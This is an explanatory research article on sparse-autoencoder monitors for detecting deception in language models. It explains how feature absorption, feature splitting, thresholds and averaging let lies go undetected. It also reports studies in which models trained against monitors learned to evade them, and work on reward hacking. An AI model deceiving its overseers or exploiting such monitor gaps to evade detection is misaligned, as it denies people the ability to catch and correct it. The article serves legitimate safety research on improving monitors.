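# How sparse autoencoder artifacts can hide deception and other dangerous concepts from monitors

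## How a sparse autoencoder can serve as a deception monitor

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active components. Researchers use SAEs mainly to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The internal states of these models are long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning, but many of the components an SAE finds are easier to interpret. For example, one is active on words that begin with S, and another on variants of the word "short". If some component were active whenever a model was lying, a program could serve as a deception monitor by checking that component while the model writes and raising an alarm when it is active.

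The case for monitoring a model's internal states is that a good lie leaves no trace in the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that a monitor can reuse these states with little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway, and can act before a harmful action is complete. The main doubt about using SAEs for this is that they lose information when they rewrite the internal states. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAEs on the first letters of words and found components that did not activate on some words where they should have. They concluded that such components may be inherently unreliable as classifiers, and named deceptive behaviour as a case where this would matter.

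### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 1,152 entries. The layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and most monitors take their activations from there.

The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the model computes it the same way whether the token was in the input or the model has just generated it. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) used this property in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* to build a monitor for the topic of a conversation. It let them train their detectors on finished transcripts and run them, unchanged, on text as the model generated it.

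A single entry of the vector seldom means anything. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept (a property the model represents internally, such as "this statement is false") corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If the unit vector $v$ points in that direction and $a$ is the activation, $v \cdot a$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $v$ to $a$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The evidence favours the weak version. Simple classifiers can recover many concepts from activations, and researchers can steer models along single directions, but there are exceptions, such as the days and months that *Feature Superposition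 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes as lying on circles in two-dimensional subspaces.

Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. The same presumably applies to lying.

A space of 1,152 dimensions holds only 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by using directions that overlap slightly, because a high-dimensional space has a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of every other active concept that overlaps with it. Representing concepts this way works if only a few are active at a time.

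The extreme case of two concepts in one dimension shows why. Let the single number be +1 when concept A is present, −1 when concept B is present, and 0 when neither is. Setting negative values to zero then recovers A, and flipping the sign before doing the same recovers B. This fails only when A and B occur together and cancel, which is less of a problem the rarer they are. Shi and colleagues note that a purely linear readout, which doesn't discard negative values, leaves at least half of the variation in each concept unexplained, however rare the concepts are. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, but it is the reason SAEs have the form they do.

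### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It has an encoder, which turns the activation $a$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero. In the original design it is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and its corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation $\hat{a}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a constant. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

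Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss with two terms, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but they penalise the sum instead because the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. They also usually fix the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, with no gain in sparsity.

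An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs with widths from about 4,000 to a million. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and earlier work found that latents were most interpretable when L0 was between 20 and 200. In an SAE with a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 100, more than 99.8 percent of the latents are zero on a typical token.

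The penalty on the sum also shrinks the latents that should be active. Newer designs avoid this by changing $\sigma$. TopK keeps the encoder's $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

The loss doesn't refer to deception or any other concept. Researchers find out afterwards what a latent responds to, often by giving a language model examples that activate the latent and asking for a short description, called the automatic label. The loss also doesn't directly weight concepts by their importance to safety. Shi and colleagues explain that squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ from how much the direction affects what the model does. Leaving out a concept with a faint signal therefore adds little to the loss,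 even if the concept has large consequences.

### From activation to alarm

To turn an SAE into a monitor, an operator has to capture activations, encode them, choose which latents to watch, set a threshold and decide what happens when the score crosses it.

Capture means recording the activation at each token in one or more chosen layers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, notes that complex concepts such as intentional deception often take shape in the middle to late layers. The activations can come from the main model or from a second one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a monitor for the Japanese technology company Rakuten that flags personal data in users' messages, and described it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. That monitor uses activations from a "sidecar", a small second model that processes the same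 text in parallel with the main one. This makes sense for personal data, which are in the text itself, but a sidecar is a poor fit for deception because whatever marks a statement as a lie may exist only inside the model that produced it.

A monitor needs only the encoder, which is half of the SAE. The decoder is used to train the dictionary, and the monitor can drop it. If the operator has already chosen a fixed list of latents, the monitor can drop most of the encoder too. Mallagundla and Patel kept 150 of 16,384 latents at each of ten layers of Gemma 3 1B, which took 1.73 million parameters, compared with 378 million for the ten complete SAEs.

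An operator can choose those latents by searching the automatic labels for words like "lying", or by comparing latents on labelled examples and keeping those that differ most between honest and deceptive text. Mallagundla and Patel compared two selection rules for detecting topics. On the larger Gemma 3 4B, one of their detectors reached an F1 score of 87.4 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as the best) when they kept the latents with the greatest total activity. It reached 96.4 when they kept the latents whose average activity differed most between topics. The gap was wider on text that the model wrote itself. With the first rule, the detector assigned 69 percent of tokens to a topic the user had asked about, and with the second, 95 percent. Topics are far easier to spot than lies, so these numbers do not transfer to deception. But the SAE was the same under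 both rules, so the weaker result came from the selection of latents and not from the dictionary.

Before setting a threshold, the operator has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training objective instead of doing what its designers intended. The monitor computes a probability for each token at each layer, averages over tokens and then over layers, and raises an alarm at 0.5. Averaging suits behaviour that runs through a whole response, but it can hide behaviour confined to a few tokens. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and the monitor assigns a probability of 1 to the five that contain a lie and 0.02 to the rest. The average is 0.03, well below the threshold. Taking the maximum would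 catch the lie, but then one token with a mistakenly high score would be enough to flag a harmless response.

A threshold of 0.5 also doesn't determine how many false alarms the monitor will raise. The usual alternative is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1 percent, run the monitor on harmless text, and set the threshold at the score that only that share of the text exceeds. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used this method with 10,000 opening messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of messages from a second collection, so the chosen rate held only for the kind of text used to set the thresholds. The harmless sample must also be large enough. Gao shows that certifying with confidence $1-\delta$ that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ requires at least $\ln\delta /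 \ln(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless cases, which is 59 cases for a rate of 5 percent and a confidence of 95 percent.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the system may stop the model, escalate the request or call in a person. A false alarm can therefore disrupt a whole task, and a task may have many steps at which one could occur. Gao calculates that if the steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of ten steps, and a 64 percent chance in one of twenty.

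### Four designs

The steps above do not specify what the monitor computes from the activation, and the table lists four common choices. In it, $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$, and $w$ and $b$ are weights and a constant learned in training.

| Design | Score for one token | Use of labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled latent | $z_j$ | To check the label and set the threshold |
| Set of latents | Sum or maximum of $z_j$ over the set | Also, often, to choose the set |
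| Latent classifier | $w \cdot z + b$, or a more complex function of $z$ | To train the classifier |
| Linear probe, no SAE | $w \cdot a + b$ | To train the probe |

A single latent is the simplest thing to inspect, and Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, include readings of individual SAE latents. A latent is more similar to a linear probe than it appears in the table. A JumpReLU latent is active exactly when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so it too is a linear classifier on the activation. The probe's weights come from training on labelled examples of the target concept, whereas the latent's weights come from training the SAE to reconstruct activations with few active latents.

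The latent's value is exactly zero below its activation threshold. A deceptive response that leaves the latent inactive therefore gets the same score as a harmless response that does the same, and no alarm threshold can separate them. A probe's score, however, is continuous, so an operator who misses too many lies can lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

Watching a set of latents helps when several of them share a concept, but it also combines their false alarms. A latent classifier instead learns how much weight to give each latent. Wilhelm and colleagues trained theirs on two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, then tested it on versions fine-tuned on a mix of the two. It reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 (on a scale where 1 is best) across three model families, measured against the judgments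 of GPT-4o, another language model. However, the training labels counted every response from the reward-hacking version as positive, whatever it contained, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the fine-tuning rather than reward hacking itself. A deception monitor trained on an "honest" and a "lying" version of a model would have the same problem.

An SAE's latents are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Barez and colleagues therefore regard linear probes as the more direct tool for a concept known in advance, and researchers dispute whether latents ever make more accurate classifiers than probes do. The other arguments for an SAE are practical. A person can check the descriptions of its latents, and the same dictionary covers many concepts. Training can also produce a latent for a concept that nobody has collected examples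 of, which is useful for deception because labelled examples of a model lying without being told to are scarce.

### Recall, false alarms and rare lies

Any of these designs can be judged at a given threshold by its recall, which is the share of true cases it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose a model produces one million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A monitor with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent catches 80 and misses 20. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest responses, so only about one in 126 alarms is for a deceptive response. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008 percent. By Gao's formula, certifying that rate would take about 37,000 independent harmless responses.

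Published results often give neither number. Instead, they give AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those no operator could use, so it can be high even when a monitor catches few cases at a usable threshold. Gao tested how large this gap can be, using a classifier on activations, without an SAE, to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The sample is small and the target was not deception, but the gap comes from how AUROC is calculated and can appear with any monitor.

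The choice of SAE partly fixes the balance between recall and false alarms before anyone sets a threshold. Chanin and colleagues compared first-letter latents across many SAEs. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when active but to miss many words, while those from SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but were wrong more often. If deception latents behave the same way, which the experiment did not test, a monitor using a very sparse SAE would raise few false alarms but miss many lies.

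### Where a concept can get lost

A monitor that records activations from a single layer can miss a concept such as deception, because the concept may be absent from that layer, or the model may spread it over several layers so that each contains only a part.

The faults specific to SAEs arise during encoding. The dictionary may have no direction for the concept, which then stays in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not rebuild. Or the dictionary may have a suitable latent that stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken over its content. With TopK, a latent can also be set to zero because $k$ others have larger values. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 percent of the latents in a poorly tuned dictionary can be inactive always or almost always, which leaves part of the dictionary's width useless.

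Even when the SAE encodes a concept, the monitor can miss it if the concept is spread over many latents and the operator watches only a few, or if an automatic label is wrong. When researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the latents are the same, so the operator has to choose which ones to watch again. If a chosen latent is active on a large share of harmless tokens, the operator has to set the alarm threshold so high that weak cases fall below it. Averaging activations over many tokens can also dilute the signal from a short lie. Even if a lie does set off an alarm, it may be one of 10,000 alarms.

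The encoding step loses information because of how the SAE was trained. The training objective favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a dictionary can achieve both while representing deception poorly. These gaps exist even if the model has never encountered the monitor. They stay the same as long as the model and the SAE do not change, so a tester with suitable labelled examples can find and measure them.

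Training the model against the monitor causes a different kind of loss, because the model can learn to evade detection. *Steering RL Training*, a set of experiments on reward hacking, describes subtracting a penalty from the reward of flagged responses or excluding those responses from the training updates. Both methods favour responses that the monitor doesn't flag, including dishonest ones that it misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could learn to evade highly accurate monitors on coding tasks by exploiting systematic flaws in linear probes and in language models that acted as judges. Monitors that don't use an SAE can therefore be evaded too. With an SAE-based monitor, evasive behaviour seems likely to end up in the gaps left by the SAE's own training, though that is an inference from the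 results on probes. Recall measured before training against the monitor is a poor guide to recall afterwards.

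## Feature absorption: latents that stay silent in particular cases

Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays silent on some inputs that contain the concept, because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. For example, in one SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, a latent for words beginning with S is active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" is active instead.

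Absorption is easy to overlook because people usually judge a latent by the inputs that activate it most strongly, and these can all be correct. The inputs it misses never appear among those examples, so neither a person nor a language model writing an automatic label would see that a "begins with S" latent misses some words that begin with S.

### Why training favours absorption

Absorption arises when two concepts form a hierarchy, where one (the child) never occurs without the other (the parent). For example, "Labrador" is a child of "dog". Suppose a model represents the parent by a unit vector $v_P$ and the child by a perpendicular unit vector $v_C$. The activation $a$ is then $v_P$ when the parent occurs alone and $v_P + v_C$ when both occur.

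Chanin and colleagues analyse a family of SAEs with one latent for each concept and an absorption strength $d$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_P = \text{ReLU}\big((v_P - d\,v_C)\cdot a\big), \qquad z_C = \text{ReLU}(v_C \cdot a)$$

$$\hat{a} = z_P\,v_P + z_C\,(v_C + d\,v_P)$$

With $d = 0$, each latent simply measures its own concept. As $d$ increases, the encoder subtracts some of the child from the parent latent, and the decoder adds the same amount of the parent to the child's direction. When the parent occurs alone, $z_P = 1$ and $z_C = 0$, so the SAE returns $v_P$ whatever the value of $d$. When both occur, $z_P = 1 - d$ and $z_C = 1$, and the SAE returns

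$$\hat{a} = (1-d)\,v_P + v_C + d\,v_P = v_P + v_C$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect at every $d$. But the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, is $2 - d$ on joint inputs, so it falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases. No other term in the loss rises to offset this. At $d = 1$ the parent latent is exactly zero whenever the child is present.

This version lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, which most SAEs do not allow. If the direction must have unit length, the child latent's value has to rise to $\sqrt{1+d^2}$. The penalty on joint inputs is then $1 - d + \sqrt{1+d^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $d = 0$ to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, at $d = 1$. This is a smaller reduction than without the constraint. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but its training still favors absorption, because full absorption uses one latent instead of two and the freed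 place can be used to reconstruct something else.

The proof covers only this family of SAEs, with perpendicular directions, fixed strengths and no added constants. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. They also note that the proof does not depend on superposition. Because the two directions are perpendicular, absorption would occur even in a model with enough dimensions to give every concept its own perpendicular direction.

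*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for an idealised SAE whose latents can take any non-negative values, with an L1 penalty and unit-length directions. An optimal solution for such an SAE cannot contain both a parent latent and a child latent unless their directions are identical.

A small change to the dictionary shows why. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and tilt the child's direction towards the parent's by a small amount $\varepsilon$. To keep the reconstruction the same, the parent latent's value has to fall by $\varepsilon z_C$ and the child latent's value has to rise by about $\varepsilon c z_C$. The penalty therefore falls by $\varepsilon(1-c)z_C$ whenever $c$ is below 1. This requires the parent latent to be positive on every input where the child is active, which a hierarchy guarantees. Full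 absorption removes the instability, because "dog but not labrador" and "labrador" never occur together.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and they don't account for the limits of a real encoder. Still, when Dorrell tested 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, no pair violated the conditions on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Some pairs did violate them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to be a parent and its child. So absorption seems to depend on which concepts occurred together in the SAE's training text. If a child became inseparable from its parent only after deployment, both latents could still be active.

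### An experiment with known concepts

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations so they could compare the latents with the true concepts. They used four concepts with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One was present in 25 percent of inputs, and each of the other three in 5 percent. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them.

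The researchers then made one of the 5 percent concepts (the child) occur only together with the 25 percent concept (the parent), and changed nothing else. The parent's latent became silent whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became a mixture of both concepts. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated concepts perfectly.

Of every 100 inputs, 25 contained the parent, and 5 of those also contained the child. The parent latent was active on the 20 that contained the parent without the child, so its recall was 80 percent. It was never active without the parent, so every alarm based on it would have been correct. More generally, full absorption reduces recall by the share of the parent's occurrences that include an absorbed child. In another of their tests, which used a variant of TopK, 60 percent of the parent's occurrences included the child. The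 SAE again showed a clear absorption pattern, and complete absorption would have reduced the parent latent's recall to 40 percent.

These experiments gave every concept a fixed strength, which is unrealistic. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, they found partial absorption, in which the parent latent is weak on some joint inputs and silent on others:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent's value |
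|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The child's decoder direction contains a fixed amount of the parent. The parent's own latent activates only when the parent is stronger than that amount, and only for the excess. Partial absorption would therefore be worst for a monitor when the concept is weak. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, a monitor watching the parent latent would miss all three joint inputs in the table, even though the parent is at full strength in one of them.

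Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child occurred with the parent 95 percent of the time and alone 5 percent, the parent latent's value on joint inputs fell to 0.67. This loss is much smaller than under a perfect hierarchy, and a monitor with a low enough threshold would still raise an alarm.

### The case of "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using the first letter of a word, because this concept has unambiguous labels and clear child concepts. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Google DeepMind has published a large collection of SAEs for it, called Gemma Scope.

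They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They recorded the model's activations at the new word and used them to train a linear probe for each letter. For each probe, they then looked for the SAE latent with the most similar encoder direction. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

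In a layer 3 SAE with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 was the best latent for S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was silent on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributed about as much of the "begins with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

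Similarity to a probe does not prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also ran two ablations. First, they set each latent to zero in turn and measured the drop in the margin between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. According to Shi and colleagues, zeroing latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

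Some other part of latent 1085 could still have been responsible, so the researchers removed only the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the test. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had been relying on the "begins with S" component inside the latent for "short", as expected from the derivation. This is good evidence of absorption, though only for one word in one SAE.

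### How often absorption occurs

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter. They started with the best latent and added others as long as each raised the F1 score of a small classifier by more than 0.03. This step keeps ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption. They then took words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents, and ran an ablation on each word.

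A word counted as a case of absorption if it met two conditions. The latent with the largest ablation effect had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect had to exceed the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorption cases}}{\text{number of the letter's words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

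The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested. The average rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs.

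An operator who chooses a wide dictionary in the hope of getting a latent for deception also makes more room for specific latents that could absorb deception. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but in the earlier comparison of first-letter latents, those from SAEs with a high L0 were more often active on the wrong words.

The absorption rate misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's content, because it counts a word only if the main latents are completely silent and a single other latent dominates. It also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so changing a latent at the original word has almost no effect. The rate therefore can't measure absorption in some of the middle to late layers, where deception often forms.

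For these reasons, Chanin and colleagues think their figures are underestimates. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that a range of other values should give similar results. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has estimated how often the test gives false positives.

### A broader measure

Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench so that it would work at every layer and include partial absorption. In place of ablations, it uses the amount of the probe's direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Let $p$ be the probe's unit direction, $z_j$ the value of latent $j$ and $u_j$ its decoder direction. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, the main latents contribute $M$ and the absorbing latents contribute $A$:

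$$M = \sum_{j \in \text{main}} z_j\,(u_j \cdot p), \qquad A = \sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} z_j\,(u_j \cdot p)$$

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the probe's direction in the activation. In the derivation above, $M$ is $1-d$ and $A$ is $d$ on joint inputs, so the score is the absorption strength $d$. SAEBench averages the score over words and reports one minus that average, so that higher is better.

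The revised score measures missed alarms less directly than the original rate does. An average of 0.3 could mean that the main latents are silent on 30 percent of words, which no alarm threshold can fix, or that they have 70 percent of their normal strength on every word, which may not matter. Chanin and colleagues prefer to count only complete silence when judging whether a latent works as a classifier. SAEBench's default settings also count any other active latent as absorbing if it has a positive overlap with the probe, so some of the measured absorption could be the slight overlap between directions that superposition produces anyway.

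Comparisons between papers also need care because "absorption" doesn't always mean the same thing. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the case where "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single direction for fruit. A monitor for fruit would still work in that case, but a monitor for apples would fail.

### Differences between SAE designs

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs trained on the same data from Gemma 2 2B. At a width of 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs, which have a hierarchical design, scored best on absorption, and the original ReLU design scored worst. P-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training, consistently did better than Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a latent from the calculation of its value. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every design, but only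 slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers reported a 30 to 40 percent advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on some measures, including absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs are named after nested Russian dolls. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, training divides the dictionary into nested parts of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. For example, a small part might contain the first 1,000 latents and a larger one the first 4,000.

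The parent and child from the derivation show how this reduces absorption. Suppose the smaller part contains the parent latent but not the child latent. On a joint input, the smaller part can output only $(1-d)\,v_P$, so its squared error is $1 + d^2$. If both parts' errors have equal weight, the loss on joint inputs is $1 + d^2 + \lambda(2-d)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss is lowest at $d = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best absorption strength is 0.05, whereas an ordinary SAE would reach 1.

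The protection depends on the parent latent being in a smaller part of the dictionary than the child. If both are added at the same stage, the calculation is the same as for an ordinary SAE. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the early latents tend to represent broad concepts that occur often. Deception is broad but probably rare in the text used to train SAEs, so its latent might be added late, at the same stage as the latents for particular kinds of lies. Every word has a first letter, so good scores on first letters may be weak evidence about a rare concept.

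Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct activations less accurately at low L0 than TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, so their latents leave out more of the activation. Above an L0 of 200, they often have no advantage on SAEBench's measures. Shi and colleagues also describe a synthetic test in which concepts occurred at a constant rate. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the concepts, and Matryoshka recovered only 0.03 percent. Imposing a hierarchy on data that lack one seems to be harmful.

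The rankings are uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated each SAE once, and their measures based on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns on a smaller model, Pythia-160M. A later audit found serious problems with two other SAEBench measures, but Shi and colleagues note that it did not test the absorption score.

Newer designs try to learn the hierarchy instead of imposing an order on the latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) require a child latent to be active only when its parent is, and add a condition that links the two in the reconstruction. They report that their SAEs find many more parent-child pairs than existing designs and do about as well on standard benchmarks. The first requirement would address absorption directly if it also holds for the concepts that matter to a monitor.

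### A hypothetical deception latent

The experiments on trained language models described here concern first letters, so their relevance to deception is an inference. A wide dictionary might have one latent labelled "deception", which is active on fake product reviews, false alibis and invented excuses, and another for deliberately false financial statements. All such statements are deceptive, so deception is the parent concept and false financial statements are the child. Under full absorption, the deception latent would be silent on these statements, and the financial latent's direction would include the deception component instead.

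An operator who searched the automatic labels for "deception" would find the general latent and could test it on a varied collection of lies. If a fifth of the lies were financial, the latent would miss those and catch the other 80 percent, which might look acceptable for an imperfect detector. The financial latent's label might mention only revenue or company accounts, in which case a search for words like "lying" would not find it.

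This kind of absorption requires the model to represent deception as a direction, and the dictionary to have one latent for deception and another specifically for *false* financial statements. A latent for financial statements in general would be a poor place to store deception, because most such statements are honest and the SAE would wrongly add deception to their reconstructions.

Absorption seems most likely for kinds of deception that are common enough in the SAE's training text to get their own latents, such as scams or accounting fraud. A very rare kind of lie may have no latent of its own to absorb the general concept, so the deception latent may well remain active. A wider dictionary would have latents for more kinds of deception.

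Deception is also a less clear-cut concept than a first letter. "Short" begins with S in every context, but the same sentence about a company's revenue can be a lie, a mistake or the truth. A model might represent deception strongly in some false statements and faintly in others, in which case absorption could be partial, as in the experiment with varying strengths. Or the model might have no single concept that covers them all, in which case a general deception latent might not exist. Whether the latents labeled as deception are active when a model lies is a separate question.

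### Why the misses do not average out

A monitor can still catch a lie when its latent misses some deceptive tokens at random, because a deceptive response usually contains many tokens. Suppose the latent has a recall of 80 percent per token, and the monitor raises an alarm if the latent is active on any token. If a response has ten deceptive tokens and the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

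Absorption can make a monitor miss many more deceptive responses than independent misses would at the same recall per token. Suppose 1,000 deceptive responses each contain ten deceptive tokens, and 200 of the responses consist of false financial statements. If the deception latent is silent on all financial tokens and active on all the others, it catches 80 percent of the deceptive tokens, but the monitor misses all 200 financial responses. If the latent instead missed each token independently with a probability of 20 percent, the monitor would miss about 0.0001 responses on average.

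Longer responses do not help in this situation, because the latent also stays silent on every additional token of the same kind. Running the monitor again does not help either, since the same activation always gives the same latent values. If an accounting firm used this monitor on an AI agent that prepared its reports, all of the relevant lies might be financial. The latent would then have a recall of zero, even if its recall in general tests was 80 percent.

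This is the worst case. A real response about finances might also falsely claim that an auditor had checked the figures, and the general latent might be active on that claim. Ordinary misses are not fully independent either, since neighbouring tokens have similar content. Average recall is not enough for testing. A tester needs to measure recall for each kind of deception, by whole response as well as by token.

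Using more than one SAE might help. Chanin and colleagues found that the letters affected by absorption varied widely from one SAE to another, so a latent in a second SAE could be active where its counterpart in the first is silent. However, training favours absorption in both SAEs, so both latents may well be silent on some of the same inputs.

### Whether a latent classifier can recover the concept

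One reply to all this is that absorption moves information without destroying it. A monitor could use a latent classifier instead of relying on the deception latent alone. In the derivation, the weights are easy to find. The score

$$s = z_P + d\,z_C$$

is 1 when the parent occurs alone and $(1-d) + d = 1$ when the child is also present. The classifier recovers the parent perfectly, however strong the absorption. For "short", it would give a positive weight to latent 1085 as well as to latent 6510.

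The reply is correct if the child latent is active in some of the training examples. But suppose the operator has examples of many kinds of lies but no false financial statements. The financial latent is then zero in every training example, so if its weight starts at zero, it stays there. The score on a false financial statement is then $1-d$, which is zero under full absorption, and the latent classifier misses the same statements as the single latent.

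Choosing latents in advance can cause the same problem. An operator who keeps only the latents whose activations differ most between honest and deceptive examples would discard the financial latent, because its activations did not differ at all. Later examples of financial lies would not help until the operator added the latent back.

A linear probe trained on the same incomplete examples could do better, because it takes the activation itself as input, and the activation still contains $v_P$ at full strength. If the probe has learned $v_P$ as its direction, its score on a joint input is $v_P \cdot (v_P + v_C) = 1$, even though the child was absent from its training examples. This result is idealised, since a real probe may learn some feature of the training examples that financial lies lack. Still, because of absorption, a monitor that uses latents may need labelled examples of a kind of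 lie that a probe would detect without them.

An operator may be able to keep the SAE and avoid this by measuring the deception latent's *decoder* direction in the activation, as one would with a probe. In the experiment with four known concepts, the parent latent's decoder direction remained correct, and only its encoder developed the gap. In the derivation, this measurement gives 1 on joint inputs at any $d$ and requires no examples of the child. However, it also picks up interference from other active concepts, which the SAE's encoder was supposed to remove.

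Labelled examples of the child are most likely to be missing for the most important kinds of deception. Examples of a model lying without being told to are already scarce, and nobody can label examples of a strategy that nobody has thought of. If the dictionary has a specific latent for such a strategy, perhaps learned from descriptions of it in ordinary text, that latent could absorb the general concept, and nobody would have a reason to watch it.

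## Feature splitting: one concept spread over many latents

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one, each active on only some instances of the concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. A punctuation monitor that used only the comma latent would catch every comma but miss all other punctuation.

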